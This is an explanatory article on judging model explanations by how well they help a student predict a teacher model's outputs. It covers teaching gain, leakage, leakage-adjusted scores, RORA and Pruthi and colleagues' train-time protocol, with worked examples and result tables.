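# Judging a model's explanations by how well they teach a student to predict it

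## What it means to learn to predict a model

Most machine-learning models in use today are neural networks. They turn an input, such as a film review or a loan application, into an output using millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody can read the reason for a particular decision off those weights. Researchers have therefore built methods to explain the output, usually by marking the parts of the input that mattered or by having the model generate an explanation in words. Different methods often produce different explanations. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) ran seven of them on the same sentiment classifier and kept the top tenth of the words from each. Only one pair of methods had more than 30 percent of these words in common.

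Explanations of a model can be compared by how much they help a student, either a person or a second model, predict the explained model's outputs on inputs the student has not seen. Pruthi and colleagues illustrate this with graduate admissions, where applicants study past applications and their outcomes to guess what the committee will do next. If applicants guess better when the committee also gives its reasons, those reasons carried information about how the committee decides. A note that the committee received too many applications would not improve their guesses, even if it were true.

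The idea of learning to predict a model grew out of a property called simulatability. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) called a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. A short decision tree meets this definition, but Lipton pointed out that a very deep one may be harder to follow than a small neural network. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed an experiment called forward simulation, in which a person gets an explanation and an input and has to say what the model outputs, "regardless of the true output". By this standard, a person who cannot follow any of a network's calculations may still understand it if they predict its outputs correctly. Most later work uses "simulatability" in this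 behavioural sense, and the predictor does not have to be human.

The teacher is the model being predicted, and the student is whatever learns to predict it. The teacher need not be good at its task. The student can be a person, a neural network trained on the teacher's answers (a fine-tuned student), or a language model that reads examples of those answers in its prompt without any change to its weights (an in-context student).

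### Attributions and rationales

An attribution scores or highlights the parts of the input that mattered to the decision. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) gives the example of a review that reads "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which a classifier labelled positive. Hase and Bansal applied LIME, a popular attribution method that fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input. LIME gave positive weight to "funny" and "moment" and a weight of −0.23 to "sucks". A student who reads these weights can see how the classifier reached a positive label for a review that most people would call lukewarm at best.

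A rationale is an explanation in sentences, usually written by the model itself. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, imagine a model that answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and adds that all birds can fly. They distinguish post-hoc rationales, which the model writes after its answer, from chain-of-thought rationales, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before the answer. Only a chain of thought can have influenced the answer, and even then it may not accurately describe what the network computed.

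Both attributions and rationales can be written as prose. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) inserted the sentences that an attribution method ranked highest into a template beginning "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The content of the resulting explanation still comes from a measurement of the model, whereas the content of a rationale comes from text the model generates.

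### Three ways to test the student

In the simplest test, the student reads the explanation of a decision and predicts that same decision, as in Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward simulation. But the explanation may contain the answer, leaving the student nothing to work out. This problem is called leakage. Hase and Bansal point out that LIME's output, for example, includes a predicted probability, from which anyone can read off the decision.

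Researchers can avoid the most direct form of leakage by showing the student one input, the teacher's answer and the explanation, then asking it to predict the teacher's answer to a closely related input. A student who reads that all birds can fly will expect the model to answer yes when asked whether penguins can fly. If the model answers no, the explanation misled the student. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, apply the same test to recent language models, for instance with two patients whose profiles differ only in age. If the model diagnoses heart disease in one and not in the other, its explanation of the first diagnosis ought to have mentioned age. Predicting the same input and predicting a related one are both single-explanation tests, because the student reads one explanation and makes one prediction.

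The third option is to let the student learn. It studies many examples with the teacher's answers and explanations, then predicts the teacher's answers on new inputs without explanations. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives a language-model student a description of the task, then a learning phase with examples, then an evaluation phase without explanations. An explanation that merely encodes the decision it accompanies doesn't help in this setup, because the student has to learn something from the explained cases that applies to the unexplained ones. Pruthi and colleagues concede that the score depends on the student and its learning method as well as on the explanations. A low score can mean that the explanations were poor or that this student had no good way to use them.

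All three tests use the same basic score. Write T(x) for the teacher's output on an input x and S(x) for the student's. Simulation accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the two agree:

A(S, T) = (number of test inputs x with S(x) = T(x)) / (number of test inputs)

The correct answer appears nowhere in this formula. If the teacher calls a glowing review negative, the student scores by calling it negative too.

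Accuracy alone does not show that the explanations helped, since a student may do well from the examples or from what it already knew. So the experimenter prepares the same student twice. One copy, S_D, learns from pairs of inputs and teacher outputs. The other, S_E, learns from the same pairs with the explanations added. Teaching gain is the difference:

G = A(S_E, T) − A(S_D, T)

In *Learning to Scaffold*, Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022) compare the explanations to scaffolding, the temporary support that teachers give students. The student has the explanations while it learns but is tested without them. A negative gain means that the student would have done better if it had learned without them.

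### A loan model with eight candidate rules

For example, a loan model might receive eight yes/no facts about an applicant, such as whether they have a steady job, own a home or have an existing account. It approves the loan when one particular fact is a yes and ignores the other seven. The student knows all this except which fact counts, so it starts with eight candidate rules.

Suppose each fact is a yes for half of all applicants, independently of the other facts. The student sees one application that the model approved. The student can rule out every fact marked no on that application, because a model that checked it would have refused. On average this removes half of the seven wrong rules, and the right rule always remains. Theorists of machine teaching call the remaining rules the version space, which *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* (2018) defines as the hypotheses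 that agree with every labelled example so far. Each further decision removes, on average, half of the wrong rules that are left, so an average of 1 + 7/2ⁿ rules remain after n decisions.

It takes at least three yes/no decisions to guarantee finding the right rule among eight, because each decision can at best halve the list. Three are enough only if the applications are well chosen. With random applications, three decisions isolate the right rule only 39 percent of the time, and five do so 80 percent of the time.

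If a true explanation of the first decision tells the student that the model approved the application because the applicant has a steady job, that one example is enough to identify the model's rule. The table compares this student with one that gets no explanations and picks at random among the rules that fit the decisions seen so far. The right rule predicts the decision on every new application correctly, and a wrong one is correct half the time.

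| Decisions seen | Rules left without explanations (average) | Simulation accuracy without explanations | Simulation accuracy with one true explanation | Teaching gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 62% | 100% | 38 points |
| 2 | 2.8 | 72% | 100% | 28 points |
| 3 | 1.9 | 83% | 100% | 17 points |
| 4 | 1.4 | 90% | 100% | 10 points |
| 6 | 1.1 | 97% | 100% | 3 points |
| 8 | 1.03 | 99% | 100% | 1 point |

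The explanation is as true and complete at eight decisions as at one, but the gain nearly vanishes because the student without explanations now predicts the model almost as well. A reported gain therefore means little without the number of examples, and a gain of zero may only show that the student had plenty of data.

With real models, too, explanations help less as the number of training examples grows. When Pruthi and colleagues trained students to imitate a question-answering model, explanations added 7.9 points to the students' score with 250 examples, 2.9 points with 4,000 and nothing with 16,000. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, trained image classifiers to tell drawings of foxes, which have triangular heads, from drawings of cats, which have round ones. Some classifiers also received a square marking the corner or curve that identified the animal. On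 a test with bare triangles and circles, classifiers trained on 50 images scored 58.7 percent without the squares and 77.2 percent with them. With 1,000 images they scored 84.6 and 91.6 percent, so the advantage shrank from 18.5 points to 7.

In theory, explanations can save a learner an unlimited number of mistakes. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) studies a learner that guesses a label and cites an earlier example as its reason. If the guess is wrong, the learner receives the right label and a feature that separates the two cases. For instance, if it calls a horse a zebra because of an earlier zebra, it is told that the horse, unlike the zebra, has no stripes. The paper constructs a learning problem in which the number of mistakes has no upper limit when the learner gets only labels, but a learner with this feedback can make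 at most one.

All of this assumes that the explanation is true. Suppose the loan model checks for a steady job but the explanation cites home ownership instead. A student that trusts the explanation scores 50 percent no matter how many decisions it sees, so the teaching gain is −12 points after one decision and −33 after three. A more careful student tests the explanation against the examples. A wrong rule fits each new random decision only half the time, so three further decisions reveal the error seven times out of eight. Such testing does not always work. Bar Oz and colleagues show that some problems are easy to learn with truthful feedback but have no reliable learning method when the feedback is sometimes wrong, a gap that does not arise in ordinary learning from labels.

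The loan model also shows how a single-explanation test on a related input can understate how much an explanation helps. In such a test, the student might see one application and its decision, then predict the new decision after one of the eight facts is flipped at random. A student that repeats the old decision is right seven times in eight, because the model ignores seven of the facts. Even an explanation that gives the entire rule can therefore raise accuracy by at most 12.5 points. Mayne and colleagues correct for this by dividing the gain by the largest gain possible, (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without), which is 1 for the true explanation here. Hase and Bansal chose their altered inputs so that the model's answer stayed the same only half the time.

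If the bank has ten regions and the model checks a different fact in each, one explained decision lets a student predict the model's decision on every related application from the same region. The explanation therefore looks perfect in a single-explanation test, though it teaches the student nothing about the other nine regions. A student that learns from one explained decision per region can predict the whole model after ten examples. Without explanations, it would need about fifty examples, five per region, to have an 80 percent chance of identifying any given region's rule.

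### The right answer and the teacher's answer

The loan model decides based on one box on a form, even though the right decision depends on whether the applicant would repay. A student with excellent judgement about borrowers would agree with the model whenever it happens to be right, without having learned anything about the box.

The teacher's prediction and the true label differ only when the teacher is wrong, and a good teacher is rarely wrong. The sentiment classifier that Pruthi and colleagues used as a teacher was right on 93.5 percent of its test reviews. Someone who judged every review correctly but had never seen the classifier would therefore reach a simulation accuracy of 93.5 percent, and only the other 6.5 percent of reviews could show whether a student knew anything about this classifier in particular. Teaching gain has the same ambiguity. A highlight on "poorly acted" raises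 a novice's simulation accuracy by showing what unfavourable reviews look like, whichever model the highlight came from. Tao and Shokri's fox and cat classifiers benefited from explanations in the same way, although they learned from the true labels and had no teacher model to imitate.

The usual remedy is to include many of the teacher's mistakes in the test. Hase and Bansal gave their participants equal numbers of correct and incorrect model outputs, and Pruthi and colleagues did the same when they tested people. Someone who always picks the correct answer on a two-way choice then scores 50 percent when predicting the model.

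Even so, knowing the task can help a student predict the teacher. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, balanced their test inputs in this way and gave language-model students only a description of the task and the class names, with no examples or explanations. On several datasets these students still scored above 70 percent. Matching all of the teacher's correct answers would give only 50 percent, so they must also have matched at least 40 percent of its errors. Perhaps ambiguous sentences mislead different models in the same way. A student can share a teacher's mistakes without having learned anything from it, so even on a balanced test, a high simulation accuracy should be compared with the accuracy of the same student unaided.

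## Explanations shown at test time and the leakage problem

Leakage inflates the teaching gain because an explanation that gives away the answer raises the gain just as a helpful one does. The risk is highest when the student sees the explanation while predicting, as in two experiments from 2020.

### The explanation game

*The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020) treats an explanation as a message from an explainer to a student. The teacher is a neural network that labels texts, for instance film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. The explainer picks a few words from the text, and the student has to recover the teacher's label from those words without knowing their order. Before the test, the student learns from many such messages paired with the teacher's labels. The student is a simple linear model, because a more powerful one might do well even with bad explanations.

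They first compared fixed ways of choosing the words. On film reviews, with ten words per message, random words gave a simulation accuracy of 67.3 percent. Words picked by gradients, which measure how strongly a small change to each word would move the teacher's output, gave 86.3 percent. Words with the highest attention, the weights the teacher itself uses to combine words, gave 93.1 percent. Longer messages helped only up to a point, after which accuracy fell. Besides the meaning of the words, the student can learn from the selection which ones mattered to the teacher, and it loses that information when it receives the whole review.

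This also makes cheating possible. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, describe an explainer that selects a single comma from every text of one class and a single full stop from every text of the other. A student that has learned this code is always right, although a highlighted comma explains nothing. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, found something similar in practice. Their model, trained to pick words from beer reviews and predict the rating from those words alone, tended to pick colours such as "yellow". Some colours can then stand for a good rating and others for a bad one. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call such messages Trojan explanations because they carry information in a form that a human reader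 would not expect.

Codes are especially likely when the explainer and the student learn together. Treviso and Martins tried this next, training both so that the student would recover the teacher's label and adding a term that pushed the explainer's internal state towards the teacher's. To discourage codes, they barred 127 common English words from the messages. They also hid the teacher's label from the explainer most of the time, and by the end of training it saw the label in only 20 percent of cases.

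Treviso and Martins chose that 20 percent as a compromise. When the explainer always saw the label, simulation accuracy on film reviews reached 99.9 percent, but the messages used a very small vocabulary. Their entropy, which is lower when the same few words recur, was 3.7, compared with 9.4 for the fixed attention method. At 20 percent, accuracy was 98.5 percent and entropy was 6.1. Treviso and Martins concluded that simulation accuracy does not capture the quality of an explanation.

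They then replaced the machine student with people, who saw the selected words in random order. Besides the film reviews, they used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The teacher decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the student saw the whole second sentence and a few words from the first.

| Texts | Explainer | Simulation accuracy, machine student | Simulation accuracy, people |
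|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Fixed attention | 93.0% | 89.3% |
| Film reviews | Learned | 98.5% | 96.8% |
| Sentence pairs | Fixed attention | 76.5% | 72.0% |
| Sentence pairs | Learned | 93.5% | 58.0% |

On film reviews, the learned explainer beat the fixed one for both machine and human students, with messages as short as "great excellent". On sentence pairs, it raised the machine's accuracy by 17 points but lowered people's by 14, and people marked themselves unsure in 65 percent of cases. Treviso and Martins took this to mean the task needs more sophisticated explainers. The same result would also be expected if the words had taken on a meaning that only the jointly trained student had learned. Entropy would not have revealed such a change in meaning, since it was about the same for both explainers on sentence pairs. Two years later, Fernandes and colleagues, including Treviso and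 Martins, wrote that optimising simulatability directly had sometimes produced explainers that selected only punctuation or very common words.

### Sorting rationales by whether they leak

A rationale can leak the answer without any code, by stating it. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, studied rationales for SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, and CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. They estimated that human-written rationales gave the answer away about 97 percent of the time for SNLI and 85 percent for CommonsenseQA. They did not see this as a fault, since a good explanation often makes the answer clear, but they wanted a score for what else the rationale contributes.

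Their student is T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters, which they trained on the teacher's answers. During training they sometimes hid the question and sometimes the rationale, so that the student could later work from either one alone. At test time it predicts the teacher's answer three times: from the question, from the rationale, and from both. If it succeeds from the rationale alone, the example goes into the leaking group, and otherwise into the non-leaking group. Within each group, the gain is

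G = (share right from question and rationale) − (share right from question alone)

and the leakage-adjusted score, LAS, is the plain average of the two gains:

LAS = (G_leaking + G_non-leaking) / 2

Suppose a teacher has answered 100 questions and written a rationale for each, with these results:

| Group | Examples | Right from question alone | Right from both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 56 | 80 | +30 points |
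| Non-leaking | 20 | 12 | 10 | −10 points |
| All | 100 | 68 | 90 | +22 points |

The unadjusted gain is 22 points, but LAS is (30 − 10) / 2 = 10 points because the 20 non-leaking rationales, which on balance misled the student, count as much as the 80 leaking ones. A person wrote one of the misleading rationales in the real data. The question was about when people buy more products, and the answer was "economic boom", but the rationale was "being able to use", one of the wrong options. The student was right from the question alone and wrong when it also had the rationale.

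Hase and colleagues compared four ways of generating rationales. In two, the model wrote the rationale from the question alone, and in the other two it wrote the rationale for a given answer. Rationales written for a given answer had a higher LAS on both CommonsenseQA and SNLI. In the best method, the model wrote one rationale for every possible answer, and a second model then scored each answer together with its rationale. This method's LAS was 10.3 points on CommonsenseQA, where human-written rationales scored 14.7, and 6.7 on SNLI, where they scored 4.3.

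The adjustment changed the ranking considerably. One model, trained both to answer and to justify its answer, gave the student a simulation accuracy of 92.3 percent on CommonsenseQA, higher than the 90.1 percent with human rationales, but its LAS was −1.3. Small differences in LAS mean little, however. This model scored 0.3 and 6.3 when the researchers retrained everything from two other random seeds, and the score of human rationales on SNLI fell from 4.3 to −1.1 when they used a different language model as the student.

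Three of the researchers also took the student's place on 600 examples. They judged that 428 of the rationales leaked, and T5 had missed 87 of these. Crowdworkers gave higher ratings to the rationales that leaked, and their ratings were only weakly related to LAS. Asking people which explanations they like would therefore favour the ones that give the answer away.

Hase and colleagues tried to train leakage out of the rationales, too. They rewarded the teacher when the student could predict its answer from the question and rationale together, and penalised it when the student could do so from the rationale alone:

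α log p(answer | question, rationale) − (1 − α) log p(answer | rationale)

with α at 0.8 or 0.9. For the model that had scored −1.3 on CommonsenseQA, the share of leaking rationales fell from 85.6 to 75.2 percent and LAS rose to 3.1. Of the four changes in LAS that this method produced, only one was statistically significant, a rise from −15.8 to −10.1 on SNLI. That is weak evidence for learned explanations, and even the improved score on SNLI was negative.

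### When every explanation leaks

Pruthi and colleagues pointed out that LAS is undefined if every explanation leaks, because the non-leaking group is then empty and has no average. They added that if all but one explanation leaks, trivial explanations can score high.

If 99 of 100 rationales repeat the answer, and the student would have been right on 66 of those 99 from the question alone, the gain in the leaking group is 33 points. LAS averages this with the gain in the other group, which has only one example. If that example's rationale turns a wrong prediction into a right one, the group's gain is 100 points and LAS is 67. If it changes nothing, LAS is 17, and if it turns a right prediction into a wrong one, LAS is −33. Human-written rationales scored below 17 on CommonsenseQA.

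The leaking group is a problem even when both groups are large. A student that can read the answer off the rationale will be right nearly every time, so its gain is roughly the share of questions it would otherwise have missed. That gain reflects how hard the teacher is to predict, and it would be much the same whether the rationale was thoughtful or only stated the answer. Hase and colleagues checked whether their two-way split was too crude by sorting rationales into as many as 100 levels of leakage, and the scores typically moved by less than a point. But finer sorting cannot help if all the rationales are at the top level.

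Later metrics tried to remove the leaked part instead. *REV* (2022) introduced a score for how much information a rationale adds to a vacuous sentence that only combines the question with the answer. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, objected that such a sentence may already determine the answer, which leaves nothing for a good rationale to add. Their own method has three steps:

1. A small model learns to predict the answer from the rationale alone. An attribution method then finds the words it relies on, which RORA treats as leaks. A small model is useful here because it tends to pick up shortcuts and miss the reasoning.
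2. A language model rewrites those words once for each possible answer, as if that answer were the right one. The rest of the rationale stays mostly the same, and so does the answer that the evaluator has to predict.
3. An evaluator model trains on all the versions, with a penalty if it does not work equally well on each. It therefore learns to ignore words that change with the supposed answer.

The score is the average of log p(answer | question, rationale) − log p(answer | question), where the second probability comes from a model that never sees rationales.

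Jiang and colleagues tested the metric on yes/no questions, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The dataset supplies relevant facts for each question, in this case that he is a person and that people can ride horses. The researchers scored four explanations: the facts alone, the facts followed by "The answer is True", a restatement of the question with its answer, and the answer alone. A good metric should give the first two similar scores and rank them above the others.

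| Rationale | LAS | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| Facts and answer | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer restated | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| Answer alone | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |

The scales differ, so only the order within a column matters. LAS was undefined in two of the four cases, as Pruthi and colleagues had warned, and in the other two it ranked the empty restatement above the facts. Only RORA produced the right order. On rationales written by four language models, its scores for individual rationales also correlated with human ratings at 0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV.

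RORA's scores depend on its settings, and they all drop towards zero if the penalty in the third step is too strong. The four language models wrote rationales for answers that the dataset supplied, so a high score means that a rationale supports a given answer well. It does not show whether the rationale would help anyone predict what a particular model will do, which is what simulation measures.

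### Withholding explanations at test time

Pruthi and colleagues avoided the leakage problem by giving the student explanations only during training. They argued that genuine explanations encode the teacher's output just as trivial ones do, so a student's success when it sees explanations at test time doesn't show which kind it was given. Treviso and Martins had earlier limited the student to a simple model, which probably solves only part of the problem.

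The comma code is useless in this setup because it only repeats a label the student already has. Pruthi and colleagues tested this with a deliberately trivial explanation that encoded the label in the position of the highlighted words, and it gave students no reliable advantage.

Some researchers still supply explanations during the test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) does so on the grounds that highlighted input words contain no additional information. But the choice of which words to highlight can reveal the model's prediction. An explainer could highlight a comma for one label and a full stop for another, even if it can only use words from the text, as in Treviso and Martins' game.

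Withholding explanations at test time does not stop every kind of leakage. Experimenters sometimes replace class names with labels such as "Class_0" so that a language-model student cannot solve the task itself. Poché and colleagues showed that explanations in the learning phase can reveal what these labels mean. They tested an explanation that only names the predicted class. A student can learn from it that "Class_0" means "surgeon", for example, and then classify new biographies using what it already knows about surgeons. This explanation beat every other one of its type that they tested, although it contains nothing about how the teacher decides. They recommend including it, or something like it, as a baseline whenever class names are hidden.

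## Explanations shown only during training

Pruthi and colleagues built a complete protocol around withholding explanations at test time. They released it in 2020 and published it in a journal in 2022, and several later experiments build on it. They were inspired by Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory of human reasoning, in which people explain how they reached a decision so that others can anticipate their next one.

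### Two training sets

The experimenter runs the teacher on n inputs and makes two training sets. D contains the inputs and the teacher's outputs, and E also contains the explanation e(x) of each output. The students S_D and S_E from the definition of teaching gain learn from D and E, respectively.

For the film-review experiments, the researchers trained a teacher on one set of reviews and divided its test set into parts for training, tuning and testing the students. The students therefore learned from the teacher's behaviour, including its mistakes, on reviews it had not been trained on.

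A gain calculated this way belongs to one student, one way of learning and one value of n. To depend less on these choices, Pruthi and colleagues propose averaging the gain over a whole population of students and several values of n:

G = average over S and n of [A(S_E, T) − A(S_D, T)]

Nobody can train every possible student, so they used four networks of different sizes and designs, with two training-set sizes for each way of learning. They chose networks because a network can study thousands of examples, while the people in Hase and Bansal's experiments studied 16 or 32. A network could copy the teacher perfectly if the explanation listed all the teacher's weights, so they allowed only explanations that a person could read, such as highlighted words.

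### How a student learns from highlights

A person can draw conclusions from a highlighted review, but a neural network can only learn from the highlights if they affect its training. So Pruthi and colleagues turn each explanation into a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every highlighted word, and use it in one of two ways.

Attention regularisation works on the student's attention weights, which are positive numbers that add up to 1. The method adds a penalty to the student's training loss:

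loss = −log p(T(x) | x) + λ · KL(h ‖ a)

The first term is the ordinary loss, which is small when the student gives a high probability to the teacher's output. In the penalty, a is the student's attention and h is a target that divides nearly all the weight equally among the highlighted words. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum of h · log(h/a) over all the words, which is zero when h and a are the same. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

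Suppose a review contains "the acting was wooden and the plot dragged", with "wooden" and "dragged" highlighted, so that h is 0.5 for each. A student with attention of 0.05 on each of these words has a divergence of log(0.5/0.05), or 2.30. Raising both to 0.4 lowers the divergence to 0.22. A student with 0.9 on "wooden" and 0.1 on "dragged" puts all its attention on the highlighted words but still has a divergence of 0.51, because the target weights the two words equally. The highlights therefore cannot teach the student that one word mattered more than the other.

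BERT, the pretrained language model used for the teacher and two of the students, computes many sets of attention weights at every layer. The researchers applied the penalty to the last layer's weights, averaged over all the sets, at the position the classifier uses to make its decision. At test time the student gets only the plain text, but training has shifted its attention towards the kinds of words the explanations highlighted.

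Multitask learning does not involve attention. The student gets a second job, which is to predict which words the explanation highlights:

loss = −log p(T(x) | x) − log p(e(x) | x)

The student uses the same network to predict the teacher's output and the highlights, with a small separate component on top for each. To predict the highlights, the network has to represent whatever distinguishes the highlighted words, and the output component can use this representation too. If the highlights contain nothing relevant to the output, learning to predict them should not help.

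For question answering, Pruthi and colleagues used explanations that link phrases. One question asks "who plays mabel's voice on gravity falls", and the accompanying passage describes an actress's roles. The explanation pairs the names in the question with "Mabel Pines" and "Gravity Falls" in the passage, since they refer to the same things. A third method, attention alignment, rewards the student for attending from each question phrase to its partner:

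penalty = −λ · log(average attention from each question phrase to its partner in the passage)

If the student gives 0.1 of its attention to one partner and 0.3 to the other, the average is 0.2 and the penalty is 1.61λ. At an average of 0.8, the penalty would be 0.22λ. The researchers also tried the first two methods on this task by marking every word that belongs to some pair, but this doesn't show which phrases go together.

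### A check with human highlights

Before comparing automatic explanations, Pruthi and colleagues checked that these methods could make use of good ones. They used film reviews in which people had highlighted the passages that would encourage or discourage seeing the film. The teacher was human, so the student, BERT-base (the smaller of the two BERT models), learned from people's labels. The table gives the student's accuracy in percent.

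| Training method | 600 reviews | 900 reviews | 1,200 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 75.5 | 79.0 | 81.1 |
| Multitask learning | 75.2 | 80.0 | 82.5 |
| Attention regularisation | 81.5 | 83.1 | 84.0 |

With attention regularisation, a student trained on 600 highlighted reviews predicted the model slightly better than one trained on 1,200 plain reviews. Multitask learning gave no improvement at 600 reviews and added 1.4 points at 1,200, perhaps because the student first needs enough examples to learn to predict the highlights.

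On question answering, the score was F1, which measures how many words the student's answer shares with the correct one. With 500 examples, students scored 28.9 without explanations, 29.7 with multitask learning, 31.2 with attention regularisation and 37.3 with attention alignment. Only attention alignment uses the links between phrases, so most of the benefit came from those links. With 2,500 examples, alignment still added 5 points, compared with 0.2 for multitask learning.

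The researchers then deleted each human highlight on the film reviews with a probability that they raised from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The students' performance fell as more highlights were deleted, with a correlation of −0.72. So the score responds to the quality of the explanations, although Pruthi and colleagues concede that this is a simple notion of quality. Deleting highlights makes an explanation less complete but not false, so the test does not show how the score would respond to highlights on the wrong words.

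### Seven attribution methods compared

In the main experiment, the teacher was a BERT-base classifier trained on film reviews from the website IMDb, and the explanations came from seven attribution methods:

- LIME fits a simple linear model, as described earlier.
- Gradient norm scores each word by its gradient, the sensitivity of the teacher's output to that word.
- Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the word's internal representation.
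- Integrated gradients adds up the gradients at 50 points on the way from a blank reference input to the real review.
- DeepLIFT compares the network's activity on the review with its activity on a reference input and traces the difference back to the words.
- Layer conductance calculates how much of each word's influence passes through the neurons of one layer, in this case the first.
- Attention uses the teacher's own attention weights.

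Each method highlighted the 10% of words it scored highest, so all the methods highlighted the same number of words. As controls, one student got no highlights, one got random highlights, and one got trivial highlights that marked the first 10% of the review if the teacher's output was positive and the next 10% if it was negative.

The table gives simulation accuracy in percent for three students that learned from 2,000 reviews by attention regularisation. The third is an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word, with an added attention mechanism.

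| Highlights | BERT-base | BERT-large | LSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6 | 93.0 | 82.1 |
| Random | 92.4 | 93.1 | 82.2 |
| Trivial | 88.3 | 92.7 | 72.4 |
| LIME | 92.6 | 93.1 | 83.7 |
| Gradient norm | 92.4 | 93.1 | 83.9 |
| Gradient × input | 92.2 | 93.7 | 83.8 |
| DeepLIFT | 93.4 | 94.2 | 83.5 |
| Layer conductance | 93.5 | 94.1 | 85.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 93.6 | 94.4 | 85.5 |
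| Attention | 95.2 | 95.4 | 84.6 |

For BERT-base, attention highlights raised the student's agreement with the teacher from 92.6 to 95.2 percent of the reviews, which removed about a third of the disagreements. Without highlights, the student reached only 94.9 percent after learning from 8,000 reviews, so it learned more from 2,000 reviews with highlights than from 8,000 without them.

LIME, one of the most widely used explanation methods, gave BERT-base no advantage. The trivial highlights lowered BERT-base's accuracy by 4.3 points, probably because attention regularisation trained it to focus on the opening of each review, regardless of where the reviewer stated an opinion.

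### How the gain changes with more data

In the question-answering experiment mentioned earlier, where the gains shrank with more examples, the teacher was a version of SpanBERT, a relative of BERT, trained to answer questions and mark the matching phrases. The student was BERT-base, and the table gives its F1 score against the teacher's answers.

| Training method | 250 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
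|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 25.0 | 37.7 | 52.6 | 61.6 |
| Attention regularisation | 27.6 | 42.8 | 54.4 | 62.3 |
| Attention alignment | 32.9 | 46.9 | 55.5 | 62.2 |
| Gain from alignment | 7.9 | 9.2 | 2.9 | 0.6 |

Pruthi and colleagues say this gain decreases with more examples and vanishes at 16,000. This is true for the last three columns, but the gain is larger at 1,000 examples than at 250.

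Image classifiers show the same decline. In *Good Teachers Explain*, Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to imitate a larger one on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The students learned from the probability the teacher gave each class, which is already much more informative than a single label. Some students also had to match the teacher's explanations, which were heat maps of the image regions behind each decision. The added penalty was 1 minus the similarity between the two networks' heat maps.

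Matching the heat maps raised agreement between student and teacher from 55.5 to 61.7 percent with 50 images per class, about 4 percent of the full collection. The gain shrank to 1.3 points with 200 images per class and to 0.4 points with the full collection.

But a gain can also grow. Fernandes and colleagues repeated the film-review experiment with a smaller pretrained network, ELECTRA, and taught the student through its attention. The table gives the change in simulation accuracy, in points, for four kinds of fixed explanation.

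| Explanation | 500 reviews | 1,000 reviews | 2,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | +3.1 | −2.3 | −1.0 |
| Integrated gradients | +1.3 | −1.7 | −0.6 |
| Attention, all layers | +1.3 | +2.3 | +5.2 |
| Attention, last layer | −0.8 | −0.3 | +6.6 |

As the number of examples grows, the student needs the explanations less, as in the loan example. But it also gets better at using them, because it has to learn from examples which kinds of words they mark. The gain can therefore rise before it falls. Multitask learning with human highlights had only begun to help at the largest number of reviews, while the gain from attention regularisation had already peaked.

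This also means a ranking made with one amount of data may not hold with another. At 500 reviews, gradient × input was the best of these four explanations and last-layer attention was the worst, but at 2,000 reviews their positions were reversed.

### Whether the ranking depends on the student

The first objection to this protocol is that it measures the student as much as the explanation. Pruthi and colleagues call this a natural drawback of using a learning model for evaluation. They tested how serious it is by ranking the explanation methods separately for each student and learning method, then comparing the rankings.

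For the comparison they used Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of explanation methods and checks whether two rankings put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / (all pairs)

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.5 means that the two rankings put three out of four pairs of items in the same order.

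Three of the four students could learn in both ways, which gives seven rankings and 21 pairs of rankings to compare. The average τ was 0.52, so two rankings put about 76 percent of pairs in the same order on average. Pruthi and colleagues call this high agreement, but the individual values run from 0.28 to 0.89. For BERT-base, the rankings from attention regularisation and multitask learning had a τ of only 0.35, while for the LSTM with attention they were nearly the same, with a τ of 0.89.

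The top of the ranking is much more stable than the middle. Attention came first in five of the seven rankings and was never lower than third, and layer conductance led the other two. DeepLIFT came second when BERT-large was trained with multitask learning but tied for last when BERT-base was. With 4,000 reviews, it raised BERT-large's score by 1.1 points and lowered BERT-base's by 1.6. Averaging over the two students would show a small loss and hide the difference between them.

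The researchers also trained the LSTM with attention using four random combinations of batch size, learning rate and two measures of network size. They reported an average τ of 0.95 among these and the original settings, but the ranks they printed suggest looser agreement. For example, two of the new students put 4 of 25 comparable pairs in opposite orders, which corresponds to a τ of about 0.65. The reported average may have been calculated differently. Attention and integrated gradients were still among the best methods under nearly all the settings, and every method did at least as well as no explanation in nearly every case.

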